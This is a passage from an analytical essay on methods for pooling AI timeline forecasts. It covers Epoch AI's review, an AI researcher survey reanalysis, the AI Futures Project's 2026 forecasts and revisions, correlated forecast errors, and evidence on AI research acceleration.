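Epoch AI's own linear pool gives 27% for 2050 instead of 29% because it averages fitted curves rather than the stated probabilities. Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to the known points of each forecast. A curve with two parameters generally can't pass through three points, so the fitted probabilities differ from the stated ones. The difference is clearest for 2030, where Epoch AI's pool gives 8% but the stated probabilities average only 6%. No model in the review gives more than 8% for that year,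 and most give less. For Karnofsky's forecast, Epoch AI fitted the curve only to his figures for 2060 and 2100. That curve gives TAI a 24% chance by 2030, but he said only "more than 10%" by 2036.

Averaging dates works for the judgements, whose medians all lie between 2039 and 2060. Their weighted average is 2045, the same as Epoch AI's pooled median. Averaging is much less useful for the models, because some of their medians are given only as "after 2100" or "after 3000". Using the earliest possible dates, 2100 and 3000, gives an average of 2102. If the median of semi-informative priors were really 2500, the average would be 2214. A linear pool avoids this problem because it uses only each model's probability by a given year, so it doesn't require a date for "much later or never".

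The weights affect the combined timeline far more than the choice between the two aggregation rules Epoch AI used. Respondent 5 gave bio anchors a weight of 0.14, and with that person's weights the linear pool gives 16% by 2050. With the weights of Respondent 3, who gave it 0.83, the result is 41%. That is a difference of 25 percentage points, while pooling odds instead of probabilities changes the result by five. By 2100, the same two sets of weights give 33% and 69%, and switching rules changes almost nothing. Epoch AI concluded that the timeline was sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology", which is true if the choice includes averaging dates.

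### The expert survey

Some of the rules stop working when there are hundreds of forecasts instead of five. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose original analysis had used a plain average of probabilities. He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and many respondents had given those answers. Averaging dates was worse. When the survey asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000.

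Replacing extreme answers with milder ones makes the geometric mean usable, but the result then depends largely on the cut-off. When Adamczewski raised answers below 10% to 10% and lowered those above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean gave roughly the same answer as averaging the probabilities. The plain average therefore treats a respondent who is 99% sure much like one who is 90% sure.

Adamczewski settled on the median, which takes the middle respondent's probability for each year. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates. In every case he plotted, the median curve was below the average curve in early years and above it later, so it implied a narrower range of dates. He had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement.

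The median works less well for combining a few weighted models. In Epoch AI's review, bio anchors has exactly half the weight, so the weighted median for 2050 could be anything from 25% to 47%.

Adamczewski also merged the survey's questions about tasks and occupations, which had separate medians of 2047 and 2116. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The choice of fitted curve hardly affected the combined result, even though some individual fits were terrible. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. Errors like that probably matter less in a large survey than in a combination of five models.

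The wording of the questions had a larger effect than the fitting. Among people asked for the year with a 50% chance of automating every task, the median answer was 20 years away. Others were asked for the probability after a fixed number of years, and their median answer for 40 years was 50%. Any pooling rule will produce a curve between the two groups' answers, but pooling doesn't show which answers better reflect what researchers believe.

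### The August 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project merges its forecasts at an earlier stage, inside a single model. The model projects "effective compute", which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. To get a date for an Automated Coder, it needs to know how much effective compute an AC requires. Lifland and colleagues estimated this in three ways:

- **Coding speed-up.** The forecaster enters today's speed-up and how fast it is growing. The model already describes how coding tasks become automatable as AI improves, and these two numbers pin down when AI can do all of them.
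- **Time horizon.** The forecaster guesses the time horizon an AC would have and extends the trend to that point.
- **Revenue.** The forecaster guesses how much a leading AI company would earn when it first had an AC. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks. Linking revenue to capability rather than to the calendar lets the forecast slow down if data center construction slows.

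Each author chose their own inputs and weights. The model ran each method separately and merged the results as a weighted mixture (a linear pool). The speed-up got the most weight. The authors thought the speed-up implied by an AC was clearer than the implied time horizon or revenue. They also expected the speed-up to follow a steadier trend than the time horizon, though they considered the time horizon easier to measure.

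A linear pool makes sense here because the methods are rival estimates of the same unknown, but it covers only the uncertainty about that unknown. All three methods use the same projections of computing power and research progress, so an error in those projections would affect the whole mixture. The methods happened to give similar dates, so another pooling rule would have changed little.

Each author then adjusted the output by hand. Kokotajlo changed the least. He narrowed his distribution slightly because the three methods agreed, and he moved it one month earlier after comparing events with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group had published in April 2025. He estimated that reality was moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed. The scenario reached an AC about 1.75 years after publication, which would take 2.33 years at 75% speed, putting the AC in mid-2027. His final median was November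 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had put his median in mid-2028.

Halstead had reasons to move the forecast both earlier and later. Early results suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions, and he expected more investment in computing than the model's older data implied. But problems with AI's reliability and alignment might hold back automation, and unknown problems would more likely cause delay. He lowered the model's chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. His median was January 2029. The adjustment is close to adding a model to the linear pool that predicts no AC before 2035. Giving that model a seventh of the weight would turn 70% and 90% into 60% and 77%.

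Lifland lengthened his timeline for the same two reasons as in December 2025: possible data shortages and undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had allowed for such mistakes earlier in 2025, when the group's previous model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he chose 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, so he adjusted again, but by less because the new model was better tested. His median was January 2030. His past success is weak evidence, since no superhuman coder had arrived and he was judging his old forecast by his newer opinions. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected an even more capable system, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.

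The group published these three forecasts without merging them, so a reader who wants one number has to choose a rule for combining them. The forecasters are informed and have largely the same evidence, which favors averaging odds. Lifland put the probability of an AC by January 2030 at about 50%, Halstead at about 60% and Kokotajlo at just under 90%. With equal weights, the geometric mean of odds gives about 70% and the linear pool about 66%. Averaging the three medians gives the end of 2028. Averaging the 90th percentiles gives 2050, mostly because Lifland's is October 2070.

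All of these figures assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues made this explicit in August because some of them had been assuming this all along, while their documentation implied that they were allowing for slowdowns. Estimating the probability that an AC will actually exist by a certain date therefore requires adjusting for possible slowdowns. For example, a 20% chance that governments or companies slow AI down enough to push an AC past January 2030 would reduce the 70% to 56%.

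## Where combined timelines go wrong

### Forecasts that share their errors

Combining forecasts works mainly because their errors partly cancel, and errors that the forecasts share don't cancel. Take n equally accurate forecasts, each with an error variance of s², and a correlation of r between the errors of every pair. The variance of their average is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of s²/m, so the n forecasts are worth

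m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.7, five forecasts are worth 1.3. If each is typically off by five years, their average is off by about 4.4 years, compared with 2.2 years for five independent forecasts. More forecasts of the same kind barely help, because m can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.4.

Measuring r requires a record of past errors, which AI timelines don't have, so people have to guess it from how the forecasters worked. In the August 2026 forecast, for example, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when the three methods agreed. He said they agreed "independently", since he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied.

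But one person guessed all of those parameters. Someone who expects fast progress will probably choose both a short doubling time for the coding speed-up and a low revenue for the first company with an AC. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried to choose parameters without looking at the results first, but Lifland saw the simple speed-up model's results before he set his own speed-up parameters.

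Shared errors would also produce close agreement. If two methods have independent errors with a standard deviation of two years, their dates typically differ by 2.8 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the dates typically differ by only 0.9 years, although each method is as inaccurate as before. Three methods with that correlation provide as much information as 1.07 independent ones, which would justify the small adjustment Kokotajlo made but not a large one.

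A reader of Epoch's 2023 review made a similar complaint about the forecasters themselves. The reader wrote that Karnofsky and Cotra had influenced each other heavily in conversation, and that a "severe echo chamber effect" was a reason to give much more weight to outside views such as semi-informative priors. The complaint is fair, but giving semi-informative priors more weight is a doubtful remedy. That forecast is independent of the others because it leaves out most of the information they are based on, and relying on it more would have made the combined timeline later just before AI started beating most people's expectations. It would be safer to count Karnofsky and Cotra as little more than one forecaster and split that weight between them.

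### Averages of different events

People who disagree about when AI will "arrive" are often forecasting different events. Mowshowitz lists six possible dates, including when some AI system has a particular ability, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation, which covers much more than AI research, was 2040. Averaging those dates gives about 2033, which isn't a meaningful forecast because the dates are for different events. Both also estimated the probability that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put this above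 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. These estimates can be meaningfully averaged because they are for the same event.

A forecaster can often convert a forecast of one milestone into a forecast of another by estimating the gap between them. In August, Halstead did this to get from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He started with the model's simulated gaps. Because the model left out AI's effect on chip research, he capped each gap at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum gap.

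Conversion is harder for surveys. The surveyed researchers' median dates for automating all tasks and automating all occupations were 69 years apart, and they gave no usable estimate of the gap between either milestone and TAI. Whoever combines the forecasts has to supply that estimate.

### Bad models in the average

Giving a bad model a small weight limits the damage, but the model still adds no information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought bio anchors was such a model. He argued in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. New techniques also keep changing how much computation a task requires. Karnofsky replied that he used bio anchors to put rough bounds on the date rather than to pinpoint it. That is a reasonable way to use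 it, but Epoch AI's review gave the model's full distribution half the weight in a linear pool.

The later evidence is more relevant to Yudkowsky's point about new techniques. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson both came close on spending and computer prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the 30% they assumed. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% growth multiplies it by 243. Averaging Cotra's estimate with Davidson's would not have corrected this mistake, since both made it.

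The model behind *AI 2027* had a different kind of problem. In 2025 a computational physicist went through its code and focused on a curve that had about 40% of the forecasters' weight. The curve started with AI that could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The first doubling of that time horizon took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

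4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about six weeks of work, roughly a thousand times the starting value. Getting there takes ten doublings, or 29 months. If AI could initially do only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, it would need 36 more doublings, but they would add only 15 months.

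The critic also objected that the forecasters had given weak reasons for the 10% figure and had put no uncertainty on it. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He disagreed with parts of its approach but accepted some of its points, withdrew one argument for the curve, and added uncertainty to the 10% in an updated version. The group later replaced the model entirely. The new one, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

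By November 2026 the original model's dates looked better than its replacement's. That doesn't vindicate the original model's curve, because it would have given a date only 15 months later if it had started from an AI that could do practically nothing. Before giving a model any weight, a forecaster can run the same kind of check by changing an input that should matter enormously and seeing whether the date moves.

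### Models against direct answers

Sometimes a model's output conflicts with the views of the people who supplied its inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Rose Hadshar and the institute later put some of their answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. Like bio anchors, this model estimates the computation needed for TAI, but it bases the estimate on how AI systems improve with scale instead of on biology.

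| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Model's median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

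The forecasters supplied only the inputs for spending and algorithms, and Epoch AI supplied the rest. The forecasters could reject the model's conclusion without contradicting themselves if they thought TAI needed far more computation than Epoch AI did.

The direct question also defined TAI by its economic effect, as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. Suppose growth this fast requires the kind of AI in the model. The superforecasters' answers are then consistent with the model if they saw a 7% chance that such AI would cause the growth by 2070, since 0.07 × 53% is about 3.75%. The corresponding chance for the experts is 25%. Neither figure is absurd, but the forecasters weren't asked to estimate this probability.

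Later evidence suggests that they underestimated AI progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. That is far above both groups' ranges, although the tournament question was about image classification. The superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*), but it achieved one in July 2025.

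Correcting the inputs would raise the model's estimate and make the contradiction larger. Forecasters should rely on the model for when AI will be capable enough, but on the direct answers for economic growth, because the model mostly estimates when the necessary training becomes affordable. Someone who accepts the model's 76% and the experts' implied 25% would multiply them to get a 19% chance of 15% growth by 2070. This is more informative than averaging 53% and 3.75%, because another forecaster can dispute either part.

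### What the track record supports

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, followed by experts, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd found that it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

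Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but the score reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

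Reweighting can't fix an error that every forecaster shares. An average with positive weights always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, so if every forecast is too late, the average is too late. Correcting for each group's usual bias can help, as with Todd's rule for company leaders, but only if the bias lasts.

Todd explains his mistakes by saying that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his predictions often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Averaging the dates from two trends has the same weakness, while a linear pool would have kept a substantial probability on the faster trend.

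This record supports only a modest change in weights for long-range questions. It covers one period of rapid progress, when anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress would have looked good. Many of the questions also measured much the same thing. If the errors on ten of them had a correlation of 0.7, the ten would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent questions.

People who were right about benchmarks may also be no better than others at predicting economics or politics. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Nardo (2026) writes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up well but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. In *AI 2027*, China centralizes its AI companies by mid-2026, but in reality they still compete with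 one another.

It therefore makes sense to move weight from superforecasters to experts, and to people like Kokotajlo, when forecasting an Automated Coder, but much less so when forecasting the chance of 15% economic growth by 2070.

### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project had also been checking its own record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. That figure was an average over categories of predictions, while the average over individual predictions was 75% and their median was 84%. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. In November it concluded that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

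METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

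Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the measured acceleration as about 1.9 times. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The three methods that agreed closely in August were all part of the model that underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3.

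A speed-up of this size in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' labor. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from a doubling of overall progress. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and computation stays on trend, labor has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of twelve times.

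Lifland and colleagues responded by trying several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of their existing model. The methods gave these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress until AI is good enough at choosing what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
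| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Use Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | during 2027 |
| Filter the AI Futures model | February 2027 |

They filtered the model by keeping its parameter distributions but using only the simulated paths that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. This is Bayesian updating by simulation, with a weight of zero for paths that contradict the evidence. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because most paths that reached 1.7 by November were growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 would imply.

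Filtering is a sensible way to update a model that is roughly right, but in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of paths would have reached 1.7. If the model's structure is wrong, those paths may have extreme parameters that make up for the error. Lifland and colleagues found no firm explanation for the miss. The simple extrapolations avoid some of the model's assumptions, but most rely on data from Anthropic over the same few months, so their agreement warrants the same caution as the agreement in August.

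Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, came to doubt how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but not faster growth in computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling that computation relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

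Tadepalli also thought the staff's reports were implausible. By his calculation, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

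His main objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. People with longer timelines often expect a delay between a superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI, because AI may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's measurements give them no reason to expect a shorter delay.

METR's findings can still change people's forecasts. Suppose two forecasters read the report and both raise, from 20% to 50%, their probability that a superhuman AI researcher arrives early enough for TED-AI to follow before 2028. One thinks there is a 60% chance that TED-AI would then follow in time, so their probability of TED-AI before 2028 rises from 12% to 30%. The other puts that chance at 10%, so their probability rises from 2% to 5%. Both could accept everything in the report and still be 25 percentage points apart.

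Kokotajlo addressed this step separately in the interview with Patel, saying he expects limitations such as AI's need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly" once automated research accelerates progress. Erdil doubted that better algorithms could sustain the acceleration for long with a fixed supply of computation and real-world data, and gave such an acceleration a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years. Kokotajlo's argument depends on automated researchers solving problems that human researchers haven't solved, but much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.
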